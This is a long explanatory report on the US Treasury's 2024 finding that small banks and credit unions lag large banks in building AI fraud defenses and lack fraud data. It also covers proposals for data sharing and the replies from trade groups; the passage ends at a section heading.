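# The US Treasury's 2024 finding on small banks, AI defenses and shared fraud data

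## The Treasury report and the gap in who can build AI defenses

In March 2024 the US Department of the Treasury reported that the largest American financial institutions were building their own artificial intelligence systems to defend against fraud and cyberattacks, while community banks and credit unions depended on outside companies for theirs. Treasury called this a "capability gap" and judged that it was widening. It also found that small institutions had too few records of past fraud to train such systems, which it called the "fraud data divide".

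### Origin of the report

Both findings come from the U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on federal AI policy, issued October 30, 2023, required the report. One sentence in section 4.3 gave the Treasury secretary 150 days to publish best practices for managing the cybersecurity risks that AI brings to financial institutions (Federal Register, 2023). Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) led the work and released the report on March 27, 2024, a day before the deadline. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

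The order asked only about cybersecurity. Treasury added fraud, reasoning that criminals increasingly commit fraud through gaps in cybersecurity and that banks' long use of AI against fraud offers lessons for cybersecurity. This shaped the report, since most of its concrete evidence for the capability gap concerns fraud. Treasury left out consumer protection, discrimination and financial stability. In its announcement, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024), Treasury stressed that the report set no requirements and neither endorsed nor discouraged the use of AI.

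### Models, vendors and core providers

An anti-fraud model is a machine-learning system that learns from past transactions, some of which the bank has labeled as fraud, and then scores each new transaction for how much it resembles the fraudulent ones. Based on the score, the bank can let the payment through, hold it for an employee to review, or refuse it. Older defenses used fixed lists and rules, such as a list of blocked accounts or a rule that flags any large transfer to a new recipient. Rules are easy to understand, but a fraudster who works out a rule can avoid triggering it. A model can weigh many details of a payment together, and the bank can retrain it when the fraud changes.

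Interviewees told the U.S. Treasury that, by 2024, a wide range of institutions had been using AI tools to detect fraud for more than a decade. A small bank can use such a tool without building it. American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud* pointed out that many outside vendors sell smaller banks access to AI-based transaction monitoring. The AI in a vendor's product sometimes comes from one of the vendor's own suppliers, a "fourth party" with which the bank has no contract.

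A small bank's most important vendor is usually its core provider, the company that runs its basic banking systems. *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024), a briefing from the Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, explains that these systems manage accounts and customers, process deposits, withdrawals and loans, and keep the books. Core providers often sell payment processing and customer support as well. Most banks and credit unions rely on them, and three companies dominate the market. MLex's *US banking infrastructure providers dominate core services market, KC Fed study says* identifies the three as FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry and puts their combined share at 72 percent of banks.

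Small banks buy software rather than build it mostly because of cost. Software takes much the same effort to design whether it monitors ten thousand accounts or ten million, and a small bank has few customers to spread the expense over and few engineers to do the work. The American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade group whose members include both large and small banks, wrote to regulators in December 2025 that community banks have limited technical staff, so their core provider affects both their daily operations and their ability to adapt to new technology. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA issues recommendations for improving community banks' core provider options* (2025) summarizes the letter.

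### Who builds and who buys

The capability gap that the U.S. Treasury describes is in building AI systems in-house. Some global systemically important banks, which an international board lists each year by measures such as size and connectedness, told Treasury that they employed hundreds of AI developers and had significantly reduced fraud. One firm, which Treasury did not name, had about 400 people working on AI for fraud prevention. Companies that sell AI services said larger firms had approached them with thousands of possible uses. Smaller firms said they lacked the IT resources and the expertise to develop models, and relied solely on third parties or core providers.

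Many institutions of every size, including large banks, told Treasury that outside companies supplied at least some of their AI for cybersecurity or fraud. The largest banks, and many midsize ones, combined models built from their own data with commercial models that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on that data. Most institutions tried to reserve their own data for problems specific to them and leave general tasks to vendors. Small banks therefore lack the choice between building and buying that large banks have.

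In a later passage on staffing, Treasury described the problem more broadly. It wrote that AI was changing so fast that the shortage of skilled people might leave "most institutions entirely reliant on third parties" for developing or deploying it. That would include many midsize banks as well. The shortage extended to lawyers and compliance officers, who have to judge a system's risks no matter who built it. Even a bank that buys all its AI systems needs someone who can question the seller. Treasury suggested training for particular roles and a set of best practices for less skilled users.

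Treasury was less clear about the cause of the gap. In the report, it blamed a lack of IT resources and expertise. In the press release, it said smaller institutions may be unable to build their own systems because they lack the internal data to train large models. Shared data would help a bank that has engineers but few fraud cases, but it would do very little for a bank with no engineers. The small institutions Treasury interviewed seem to have had both problems, since they said they would be short of data even if they overcame the other limits.

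Some smaller institutions also had trouble getting their own data from their core providers, a problem the report covers in only one sentence. A bank that cannot readily extract its transaction history cannot train a model on it, and will struggle to give it to a competing vendor whose fraud tool it prefers. Alcazar and colleagues noted that the structure of the market may make it difficult to switch core providers. Data access was still a complaint in late 2025, when the ABA, according to ABA Banking Journal, asked regulators to encourage it, along with common technical standards for connecting a bank's systems to other software.

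### Control and the cloud

According to the U.S. Treasury, a small bank that buys an AI model has less control over it than a bank that builds its own. A bank that develops a model can oversee how its staff build and test it, can see how it works, and has the data it needs for model risk management, the process banks use to check that their models are sound. A bank that buys one sees only what the vendor chooses to disclose. Interviewees complained that vendors' descriptions of AI products did not match how the banks understood them to work. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body that works with the government on security, added in a paper annexed to the report that vendors varied in how much they revealed about their testing.

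These are all advantages of governance. Treasury did not argue from them that in-house models catch more fraud than vendor models. Large banks reported falling fraud, but they also had far more data and staff, so their results don't show that in-house models work better. A small bank with a poor in-house model could easily be worse off than one with a good vendor model.

Treasury nevertheless thought the gap "not insurmountable" because of cloud computing, which lets a bank rent storage and processing power from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of running its own machines. Cloud companies increasingly offer the computing capacity and analytical tools that AI needs, and an institution that already keeps its records in the cloud can train or run a model there without moving the data first. As those tools spread, Treasury expected that more institutions might develop their own models,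 and that the experience of the first to do so might help later ones do it faster.

Treasury wrote that the gap could close if firms can move to the cloud, but it conceded that firms already there would have had longer to experiment. Moving to the cloud does not give small firms fraud records or the engineers they said they lacked. If a core provider holds a bank's data, the bank may also need the provider's cooperation before it can move anything.

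### What the evidence can bear

The report is based on 42 interviews that Treasury held in late 2023 and on the FSSCC paper. Treasury says its observations reflect the participants' perceptions and are not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage". It did not survey how many institutions build AI or buy it. It also did not measure the gap at two points in time, so the claim that the gap is *widening* depends on the impressions of people in the industry. Treasury wrote that there "appears to be" such a gap. The figure of 400 employees comes from one firm's account of itself, and the report gives no figure for a small institution to compare it with.

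An annex lists the 42 participants. About five are small institutions: Chesapeake Bank, Lewis & Clark Bank, Optus Bank, Passumpsic Bank and Northwest Preferred Federal Credit Union. Ten are much larger banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Most of the others are technology companies, consultants, trade associations and public bodies. Treasury also heard from two of the three big core providers, FIS and Fiserv.

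The five community banks and credit unions that Treasury interviewed can reliably describe their own situation, including whether they employ anyone who can build a fraud model. They are much weaker evidence about the thousands of institutions that Treasury did not interview, some of which may have better vendors, more staff, or no AI at all. Treasury also did not report how many of the five made each complaint, including the one about core providers and data.

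Trade associations might have supplied what was missing. The list includes the ABA but not the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the main association for community banks, or any credit union association. Their views may still have reached Treasury through the FSSCC's research committee, which was a participant and held discussions in the fall of 2023. *Financial Services Sector*, a page from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the ICBA and two credit union associations as members of the council, alongside the ABA. The annexed paper does not identify who spoke in the discussions. It does mention that some smaller institutions were in the first stages of using AI against fraud, which is slightly more hopeful than the main text.

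Soon afterwards, in June 2024, Treasury's chief AI officer, Todd Conklin, urged bankers at an ABA conference to answer a public request for information on AI. He said it was critical to hear from "especially our smallest institutions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024). The U.S. Treasury's follow-up report that December, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, recorded concerns similar to those raised in the interviews, including smaller firms' lack of resources and their dependence on third-party providers. These responses are still opinion, but they came from an open call for comment and not only from the organizations Treasury had interviewed. It seems fairly safe to accept that a gap exists, but its size and whether it was growing are less certain.

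### Treasury's two pledges and the April 2024 briefing

The U.S. Treasury made two pledges on the capability gap. It would try to bring core providers together with FSSCC members, the agencies that oversee the providers, and consumer advocates to learn how the providers were developing AI for cybersecurity and fraud. It would also explore work with trade associations to extend small institutions' access to AI. Neither pledge came with money or a deadline. Both also addressed something slightly different from the gap Treasury had defined, which was in the ability to build AI defenses. Better products from core providers would improve a small bank's defenses but would not help it build its own. That is probably the more realistic goal for a bank with a handful of technical staff, but it relies heavily on the core providers.

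Conklin and industry representatives set out the next steps on April 18, 2024, at the ABA's headquarters in Washington. Treasury and the industry would continue to meet monthly on topics including the gap between large and small institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking sector, regulators announce joint effort to address AI risks* (2024). Conklin said at the event that government and industry had previously identified challenges together without materially addressing them, but that this had changed. Some of the cooperation continued under the next administration, when the U.S. Treasury under Secretary Scott Bessent described a later partnership between the FSSCC and a committee of financial regulators that worked on gaps in the sector's use of AI.

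In CyberScoop's *Treasury official*, a news account of the April briefing, Conklin distinguished between cybersecurity and fraud, a distinction that is easy to miss in the report. He thought the industry had done "very well" at narrowing the gap between large and small lenders in cybersecurity. But he saw the largest institutions pulling ahead on fraud, with a "significant reduction" at some of them thanks to AI, and he wanted the smallest to have "the same advantage from a defensive perspective". He said "multiple core providers" had already joined the talks and had a significant part to play.

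Paul Benda, who ran the ABA's work on fraud and cybersecurity and was vice chair of the FSSCC, began by saying that "small institutions simply don't have the same volume of data" to train on. He also said they might not have the same high-end systems, and asked whether large banks could share what they had learned from testing AI in sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes don't harm customers.

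## The fraud data divide and the case for sharing

Treasury's second finding, the fraud data divide, centers on the shortage of data that Benda described. Although a bank that lacks engineers can try to hire some, it cannot create a fraud history that its customers never had. The obvious place to look for more data is the records of other institutions.

### Treasury's argument

The U.S. Treasury wrote that the accuracy of anti-fraud models depends directly on the scale, scope (the variety of datasets) and quality of their data. A model needs many examples of a fraud to separate the pattern from coincidence. It also struggles to detect schemes that are missing from its data, and if employees have labeled legitimate payments as fraud, it will learn those mistakes.

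Because large firms have more customers, they have more data on past fraud to learn from. Small institutions don't have as much, so more staff and better systems alone would not solve their problem.

Cybersecurity offered Treasury a model for sharing fraud data. Since 1999 the industry has shared cyber threat information through FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Institutions were also increasingly giving anonymized cybersecurity data to their vendors, who used it to improve detection for all their customers. A small bank can therefore learn from an attack on another bank. For fraud, Treasury found only limited sharing outside "certain efforts in banking", and no clearinghouse that could pass data on quickly and serve institutions of every size. A large bank can manage without one because its own records are extensive. Treasury concluded that the lack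 of sharing probably hurts small institutions more, and that shared data would support better detection tools and help institutions notice new kinds of fraud.

The claim about the clearinghouse holds up when read with its conditions. Some sharing services already existed. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists two from Early Warning Services, the bank-owned company behind the Zelle payment network. One has notified members since 2018 when they receive payments reported as fraud, and the other has scored payments for risk since 2021, but both are built around Zelle. In August 2024 a work group of 30 fraud and payments experts, with administrative support from the Federal Reserve, recommended that the industry consider a common solution or set up an independent exchange for scam information. The Aspen Institute counted many more platforms by November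 2025, though none held all the data needed.

Most of the financial institutions that Treasury interviewed wanted better collaboration on fraud. In a comment to Treasury, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) cited a survey of 158 institutions in which more than three in five rated consortium data, meaning records that several institutions pool, as critically or very important. Only 16 percent took part in such a pool, so the main obstacle is probably not lack of interest.

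Treasury gave no measurement of how much accuracy a bank gains from more data, and the first few thousand cases may improve accuracy far more than the next million.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent and that the frauds fall evenly into ten kinds. A small bank with 2 million transactions a year would see 200 frauds, or 20 of each kind. A very large bank with 5 billion transactions a year would see 500,000, or 50,000 of each kind.

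Suppose each bank tests a model that catches 70 percent of one kind of fraud. The usual 95 percent margin of error for that rate is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), where *n* is the number of fraud cases in the test.

| Institution | Transactions a year | Cases of each kind | Margin on a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small bank | 2 million | 20 | about 20 points either way |
| Pool of 100 such banks | 200 million | 2,000 | about 2 points |
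| One very large bank | 5 billion | 50,000 | about 0.4 points |

The small bank cannot tell whether its model catches half of these frauds or nine in ten. The divide also affects banks that buy a model instead of building one, because a year of a small bank's own cases could not reliably show whether one vendor's product was better than another's.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases cut it to a tenth. Most of the improvement comes early. Pooling the small banks' cases cuts the margin to 2 points without any records from a large bank, and the very large bank's 50,000 cases improve on that by less than 2 points. Small institutions may therefore have enough data for common kinds of fraud without matching the largest ones, but even a pool might contain only a handful of cases of rare kinds.

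*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn, whereas the discussion above concerns how well a bank can measure them. The team, which included staff from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and the Royal Bank of Canada, generated artificial transactions for five imaginary banks. Each bank had 200,000 records, roughly 1,000 to 1,200 of them fraudulent, and its own mix of fraud types.

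The team compared models that each bank trained alone, a model trained on all the records in one place, and a model trained by federated learning. In federated learning, each bank keeps its transactions and trains a copy of the model on them, then sends only the resulting model settings to a central server, which averages the settings and returns them for another round. The researchers scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The banks' separate models averaged 0.643, the federated model 0.903 and the model with all the records 0.925.

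Most of the gain came from types of fraud that a bank had not seen in its own records. This supports Treasury's point about scope, because each imaginary bank had far more fraud cases than the small bank in the calculation above and still did badly alone. But the design favored sharing, because Roth and colleagues created the frauds from fixed rules and divided the types cleanly among banks of equal size. Real fraudsters change their methods, and a real pool would combine community banks with institutions thousands of times larger. The experiment is decent evidence that sharing can help a model learn, but it doesn't reliably show how much a particular community bank would benefit.

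The calculation also treats every case in the pool as equally useful to every member, which is too generous for three reasons.

- Customers differ. A large payment to a new recipient may be routine at a bank that lends to farmers and alarming at one whose customers are mostly students. A pooled model could fit both banks badly.
- So do labels. Eric Woodward, one of the architects of Early Warning Services, described to Fintech Nexus a gambler who loses a sports bet and disputes the card charge to get the money back. One bank might record that as fraud and another as an ordinary dispute. A pool that mixes both practices teaches the model two definitions.
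- Several banks may report the same case. The sending and receiving banks can both record one payment, and a single gang can use one scheme at ten banks. If every case in the pool appeared twice, its 2,000 records would contain only 1,000 separate frauds, and the margin would rise from about 2 points to almost 3.

### The 50 percent claim, displaced fraud and consolidation

One large firm told the U.S. Treasury that it had developed AI models using only its own historical data, and that these had reduced fraud by an estimated 50 percent. Treasury did not name the firm, give a baseline or period, or say whether the 50 percent referred to the number of frauds or the money lost.

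Even if the figure is accurate, it is awkward evidence for sharing. It suggests that a firm with enough data of its own can do well without anyone else's. It supports a shared pool only if many small banks' combined records would work about as well as one large bank's. The firm may also have owed much of its success to its engineers or to the weakness of its previous system.

Treasury predicted that fraud blocked at large firms "would likely shift" to more vulnerable places, such as small institutions. It did not attribute this prediction to interviewees or cite data for it.

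The prediction is more plausible for some frauds than for others. A criminal who opens accounts under invented identities can try another bank after a refusal. Someone who steals a customer's password can't use it at a different bank, although he may pick easier victims next time. Some fraud may also stop if the remaining targets aren't worth the effort.

If blocked fraud moves to other banks, the 50 percent reduction at one firm overstates the gain to the banking system, and better defenses at the largest banks leave small ones worse off than before. Sharing fraud data would then protect small banks from the harm caused by those better defenses. If the fraud mostly disappears, small banks still have weaker defenses, but the progress of large banks does not harm them.

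Several interviewees told Treasury that without support for small institutions, there may be a risk of "future consolidation towards larger institutions", which have the data and technical talent to use AI. Treasury reported this as their view and did not explain how it would happen. Presumably, fraud losses and the cost of defenses would reduce a small bank's profits until its owners sold to a larger one. But small banks also sell for other reasons, and Treasury did not estimate how much more likely fraud would make a sale.

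### What Treasury proposed

Treasury described several efforts to narrow the divide, some of which were already under way outside the government.

- The ABA would run an information exchange on fraud and other illicit finance. Its president, Rob Nichols, had announced the pilot in November 2023, and about 20 banks were helping to develop and test it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Nichols* (2023).
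- The federal government might add its historical fraud reports to a "data lake", a large common store of records, on which institutions could train AI.
- Treasury would work with the financial sector, including the ABA and FS-ISAC, to improve the sharing of fraud data from Treasury itself.
- Treasury's chief AI officer would assemble an anti-fraud "surge team" from across the department. Its job was to make sure that Treasury used all its available information, both for the industry's benefit and in its own operations.
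- The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, and the core providers might help small institutions benefit from advances in anti-fraud AI.

Treasury also credited the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), an advocacy group for large banks, with trying to close the information gap. According to American Banker, the BPI is doing this through BITS, a forum in which bank executives work together on cybersecurity, fraud and policy advocacy.

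Treasury committed much more firmly to some steps than to others. It wrote that it "will" convene the surge team and work on sharing its own data, but that the government "may be able to" contribute to the data lake. It said FinCEN and the core providers "might" be well placed to play a critical role, but assigned neither a task.

The list also mixes fraud alerts with data for training models. American Banker reported in 2023 that the ABA designed its exchange to give banks the names and account details of suspected scammers almost in real time, so that they could freeze accounts or stop payments. That can protect a small bank even if it has no model. Training a model requires a large history of transactions, with reliable labels on the fraudulent ones and plenty of legitimate payments for comparison. Alerts might build up into such a history over time, but the data lake was the only proposal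 that Treasury explicitly tied to training AI.

Financial institutions sent FinCEN more than 680,000 reports of possible check fraud in 2022, nearly double the number for 2021. The reports describe suspicions, so a model that treats every one as confirmed fraud would learn from many errors.

Core providers may be the most natural hosts for a training pool, because each already runs the systems of many small banks and could build the resulting model into products those banks use. That would suit the current industry. PYMNTS's *Treasury Report Finds 'Significant' Gaps in AI Fraud Prevention* cited a 2023 survey in which only 14 percent of financial institutions said they built their own anti-fraud AI. Most of the rest could do little with raw records. But small banks would depend even more on core providers, and some already had trouble getting their own data from them.

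Treasury cited its own experience with AI, which had helped its Bureau of the Fiscal Service recover more than $375 million. The bureau began using AI at the start of fiscal year 2023 to detect check fraud in near real time and speed up the recovery of suspicious payments from financial institutions, according to the U.S. Treasury's February 2024 press release, *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*. The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud* put the figure for fiscal 2024 at about $1 billion. These sums suggest that Treasury knew how to use AI on its own payments, but they did not come from banks pooling data. They also measure money recovered from financial institutions rather than a reduction in fraud.

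### Privacy and bias

Treasury acknowledged that collecting, storing and sharing fraud records puts customers' privacy at risk, because the records can contain transaction histories and details of personal behavior. It called for "robust data protection and privacy practices" and raised the idea of a government data lake with "appropriate and necessary safeguards", which it did not specify.

Industry representatives also warned that historical fraud data could be biased, for example by overrepresenting certain demographic groups. If a bank's staff investigated one group's payments more closely, they would find more of that group's frauds, and a model trained on the data could treat the whole group as riskier. If the bank added its data to a shared pool, this bias could influence decisions at all the other banks using it. Treasury mentioned the problem but considered it beyond the scope of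 its report.

The participating firms thought data anonymization and algorithmic transparency could mitigate "some of these issues". Anonymization suits a shared pool of training data better than an exchange of alerts, since a bank cannot block a suspect's account without knowing which account it is. Neither remedy corrects biased labels, though transparency could help people find the bias.

Federated learning avoids putting customers' records in one place, but the finished model can still reveal something about its training data. Roth and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what anyone could infer about a single transaction. The noise lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879 under a fairly loose privacy setting, and to 0.791 under the strictest one they tried. They also assumed that every bank took part honestly, so their results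 do not cover a bank that corrupts the shared model.

### How the press told it

A week after the report came out, American Banker ran the headline "Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud" and attributed the quoted words to the report. The phrase does not appear in the report but comes from the U.S. Treasury's press release, which PYMNTS correctly credited. AFP's *US flags data gap as banks deploy AI in fraud prevention* (2024) also quoted the phrase.

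The phrase is a fair summary, because Treasury wrote in the report that firms shared too little fraud data to train anti-fraud models. "Accuses" is harder to defend, because Treasury did not blame banks for holding data back. It described the lack of a clearinghouse and reported that most institutions it spoke with wanted more collaboration.

Other outlets changed the finding in different ways. National Mortgage News' *Treasury report examines gaps in banks' AI risk management* described a divide between large and small banks "in their ability to detect fraud", which Treasury had not measured. Nawrocki (2024), in *AI-Related Fraud Threatens Smaller Institutions*, wrote that small institutions were increasingly vulnerable to AI-generated fraud, but the fraud data divide concerns the data banks need to defend against fraud of any kind, including forged paper checks.

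## How small banks, credit unions and consumer advocates replied

Groups that represent small institutions and consumers said little about the March 2024 report itself. Most of their views on its findings appear in letters responding to other requests for comment: one from Treasury on AI in the summer of 2024, one from three bank regulators on payments fraud in 2025, and one in 2026 from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. A group that did not mention a Treasury finding in these letters did not necessarily accept it.

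### Community banks and AI from vendors

The only direct response from the ICBA, which represents community banks, was a news item for its members. ICBA's *Treasury spotlights AI risks for financial sector* (2024), posted the day after the report came out, listed Treasury's recommendations on gaps in in-house AI, training data and skilled staff. The ICBA neither disputed nor endorsed the findings.

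The ICBA took more of a position that August, when it answered Treasury's request for comments on AI. Its summary of the letter, *Agencies don't need specific regulations on AI* (2024), opposes AI-specific rules because they might stifle banks' use of AI and because regulators' existing guidance on models could already cover it. The ICBA also considered existing privacy law strong enough. It described banks as early adopters that had integrated AI effectively, a more favorable account than the one Treasury gave from its interviews. An association arguing against new rules has a reason to present its members as competent users. The summary doesn't mention a shortage of fraud data.

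In 2025 the ICBA wanted safe harbors, or protection from liability, for banks that use industry-standard AI tools, according to Independent Banker's *AI can help community banks if regulated properly*. That October, ICBA (2025) asked the White House for contract guidelines that would make AI vendors more transparent and model-risk rules that scale with a bank's size and a model's complexity.

The ICBA made its fullest case in July 2026 in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB. It wrote that community banks generally do not develop sophisticated AI. A core provider or fraud vendor adds AI to a service the bank already uses, so the bank can end up with a model it did not choose and whose training data it cannot see. The bank cannot test or document that model as its developer could. The ICBA therefore asked the FSB to accept "reasonable reliance" on qualified providers and independent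 assurance. It also wanted banks to be free to adopt AI gradually, keep to low-risk uses, or decline it where the costs outweigh the benefits.

On this view, most community banks do not need to close the capability gap as Treasury defined it, because they do not need to build AI. They need good products, and supervisors who do not expect them to match the technical capabilities of the world's largest banks. In the ICBA's outline, a bank picks a specific problem, finds vendors through a program such as the ICBA's own ThinkTECH Accelerator, checks them, and tests the product in a controlled setting before using it widely.

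That is a sensible plan for a bank with a handful of technical staff, but only if someone competent has checked the product. A pilot at one small bank may involve too few frauds to show much about whether the product works. Declining AI is also risky, because if Treasury was right that fraud moves to weaker targets, a bank that opts out may attract more of it. In June 2026, ICBA (2026) warned the Senate Banking Committee about AI-generated fraud and hoped for "equitable access" to federal AI security resources.

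The Financial and International Business Association (FIBA, 2024) told Treasury that cost and expertise were the main barriers to small institutions buying AI. The trade group mainly represents cross-border banks, some of them very large. It said that vendors' salespeople often could not answer technical questions about their own products, and that small institutions hesitated to use tools they could not assess. FIBA wanted banks to have access to the experts who had built the products.

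### Credit unions, training costs and source code

America's Credit Unions (2024), the main credit union association, also answered Treasury's request on AI that August. It cited the March report once, in a footnote on using generative AI to streamline alerts and investigations, and did not discuss the fraud data divide.

The association's letter said AI was not yet widespread among credit unions, although most were at least considering it. They generally preferred partnerships to building their own models because training one from scratch is expensive. The association cited an industry estimate that computing alone can cost millions of dollars, even for a narrow-purpose model. That seems high for a conventional anti-fraud model, which can be fairly small, and a credit union would probably spend more on staff to build and maintain it than on computing. Either way, few small credit unions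 could afford the project. Many credit unions already had some protection through fraud tools that outside companies bundle with debit and credit cards, and some of these tools use machine learning.

The association also described unsupervised learning, which complicates Treasury's argument about data. An unsupervised model is trained without labels marking which payments were fraudulent. It learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags whatever does not fit. The association wrote that institutions generally prefer this ability when fighting fraud because it can catch schemes nobody has recorded yet. A credit union with very few confirmed frauds could in principle train such a model on its own members' ordinary payments. It would still need known frauds to check how many the model catches, and unusual payments are often legitimate.

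America's Credit Unions worried most about how examiners would treat AI. If regulators demanded source code or other technical details, a credit union using a vendor's proprietary model might be unable to supply them. Large institutions could handle such demands more easily, so strict scrutiny would favor them. The association wanted examiners to judge models by their results, and proposed scaling risk controls to how much an institution relies on a model.

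The association held to this position two years later. CU Times reported that in June 2026 it told the Senate Banking Committee that reviews of source code and model weights would place "significant and impractical burdens" on credit unions that depend on vendors. By then it also told senators that some credit unions used machine learning to catch check fraud and account takeovers before they lost money.

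### Why Section 314(b) may not cover ordinary fraud

Both associations said much more about fraud data in September 2025, in reply to a request about payments fraud rather than AI. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators had asked how they could help reduce fraud in checks, wires and other payments (Federal Register, 2025). Morris (2025), who directs innovation and technology policy at America's Credit Unions, replied that legal uncertainty was often the main barrier to sharing fraud data.

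The argument starts with Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which gives financial institutions a safe harbor when they share information to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorist financing. The safe harbor covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts, so if a bank met the conditions, a customer could not sue it for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

Fraud and money laundering are different. Someone who steals a check from a mailbox, changes the name on it and deposits it has committed fraud. Laundering typically involves moving or disguising the proceeds of a crime, and the federal statute lists the crimes whose proceeds it covers. A credit union may see the altered check and never learn where the money went.

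FinCEN eased the problem in a December 2020 fact sheet. As Morris explained, the fact sheet clarified that an institution can share information if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to activity that *may* involve money laundering or terrorism. The institution does not have to identify the proceeds of a particular crime or firmly conclude that the activity is suspicious. It can also share information about attempts, such as an effort to recruit money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts.

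As of September 2025, institutions still needed some suspicion of money laundering or terrorism to share information. Morris concluded that sharing information about a fraudulent check might be inappropriate without that suspicion. It is hard to judge whether a single case meets this requirement, and credit unions' caution about liability limited even informal calls between fraud departments.

Morris asked regulators for guidance permitting as much sharing as possible, and for help persuading Congress to change the law. Congress could extend Section 314(b) to general financial fraud or add to the existing exceptions in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The U.S. Treasury explained in its December 2024 report that the act generally bars financial firms from giving customers' nonpublic personal information to unaffiliated companies unless the customers have received notice and a chance to opt out.

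Morris also wanted limits on liability for institutions that follow an agreed framework. Without such limits, an institution that shares a warning risks a lawsuit, perhaps from a customer it wrongly suspected, while other institutions benefit by avoiding losses.

This case is stronger for fraud alerts than for training data. A model also needs records of legitimate payments, and a bank has no reason to suspect laundering in most of them. Even if Section 314(b) covered every kind of fraud, it would seem to leave those records out. A shared pool of training data would probably need a privacy exception, unless the banks used federated learning.

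Others also wanted changes to Section 314(b). Stamper, writing for Bankers' Bank, supported a wider safe harbor. Milhorn and Knight, who lead associations of state bank and credit union regulators, objected to the approval process, which a wider safe harbor would not speed up. Each institution must approve a request before sharing, and they said the delay can be critical when fraud schemes change quickly.

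### Common definitions and disputed checks

Police and credit unions sometimes classify the same fraud differently, and legal permission to share their records would not make those records consistent. Morris wanted regulators to promote the Federal Reserve's FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier, which give institutions standard categories for fraud and scams. Morris thought any standard should prioritize those who can stop the crime over those who collect data for supervision. Anchin (2025), writing for the ICBA, also saw "significant potential" in the two classifiers but said community banks needed specific instructions for using them.

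Banks could adopt the same categories and still disagree about which one a case belongs in, because the classification can determine who bears the loss. Dempsey (2026), a community banker who testified to a House subcommittee for the ICBA, described a dispute over one check. The large bank that took the deposit called the check counterfeit, which would put the loss on Dempsey's bank. Dempsey maintained that someone had altered a real check, which would put the loss on the large bank. Dempsey's bank spent eight months trying to reach the large bank about the claim.

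Morris reported that some institutions claim without basis that a check is counterfeit to defeat a claim that it was altered. If both banks in such a dispute reported to a shared pool, the pool would list the same check as two kinds of fraud. The pool could wait to list the check until the banks settled, but its data would then be months late.

These disputes also affect how to read Treasury's account, in which AI protects large banks and fraud moves to small ones. Anchin wrote that criminals frequently open the accounts they use for check fraud at large institutions, and that community banks worried about how little those institutions verified. A large bank could use AI to reduce its own losses while criminals used its accounts to cash checks stolen from a small bank's customers. Anchin gave no figures, and the ICBA's members compete with the large banks they criticize. But if the complaint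 is right, better screening of new accounts at large banks might help small banks as much as improving the small banks' own models.

### A free central database

Anchin proposed that regulators create a single fraud database, free to every financial institution, with historical records and real-time warnings. Anchin wanted the Federal Reserve to run it because the Fed already helps clear checks and could guarantee equal access. Anchin considered the most urgent need to be a collection of images of known fraudulent checks, which would help banks spot altered checks and stop people from depositing the same check twice.

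Anchin suggested that without a common source, smaller institutions risked being "shut out" of more sophisticated and costly data. This is the closest the ICBA came to discussing the fraud data divide that Treasury described. Anchin stressed the price of other people's data, along with privacy and antitrust worries that discourage banks from sharing, rather than Treasury's emphasis on how few fraud cases small institutions have of their own.

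Morris also supported a free central database. Credit unions and banks that chose to contribute data would get access in exchange. Ideally, a coalition of financial agencies and law enforcement would maintain it, and agencies would use the contributed data only against fraud, not for other supervision. Otherwise, an institution may hesitate to report its own losses to the agency that examines it. Morris suggested that the database could use AI to label incoming records. This would save work for small institutions but could also repeat one labeling error across the whole pool.

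The small-bank groups disagreed on how much reporting to require. Anchin wanted the Federal Reserve to make fraud reporting compulsory for checks, wires and ACH transfers (the batch payments behind direct deposit), as it already did for its instant payment service, FedNow, with automation to keep the burden on community banks low. Morris wanted collection to be voluntary as far as possible. Stamper thought a central system could help but opposed new data-collection duties for community banks. Schroeder (2025), for Illinois community bankers, favored "robust but targeted" collection by the Federal Reserve. In Texas, Williston asked for a secure platform that would let banks, payment companies and police exchange information in real time.

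A voluntary database would have trouble attracting the largest banks, which hold the most records and have the least to gain from anyone else's. For small institutions, the obstacle may be the work involved. Morris noted that not every institution can answer other banks' calls or maintain detailed transaction data, and therefore asked for federal grants to pay for better data and the staff to manage it. Without that help, the staff shortage that causes the capability gap could also keep small institutions out of the database meant to help them.

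Both associations had warnings about current fraud mainly in mind. Neither specified the records that a pool would need to train a model.

### Consumer advocates on sharing and lost accounts

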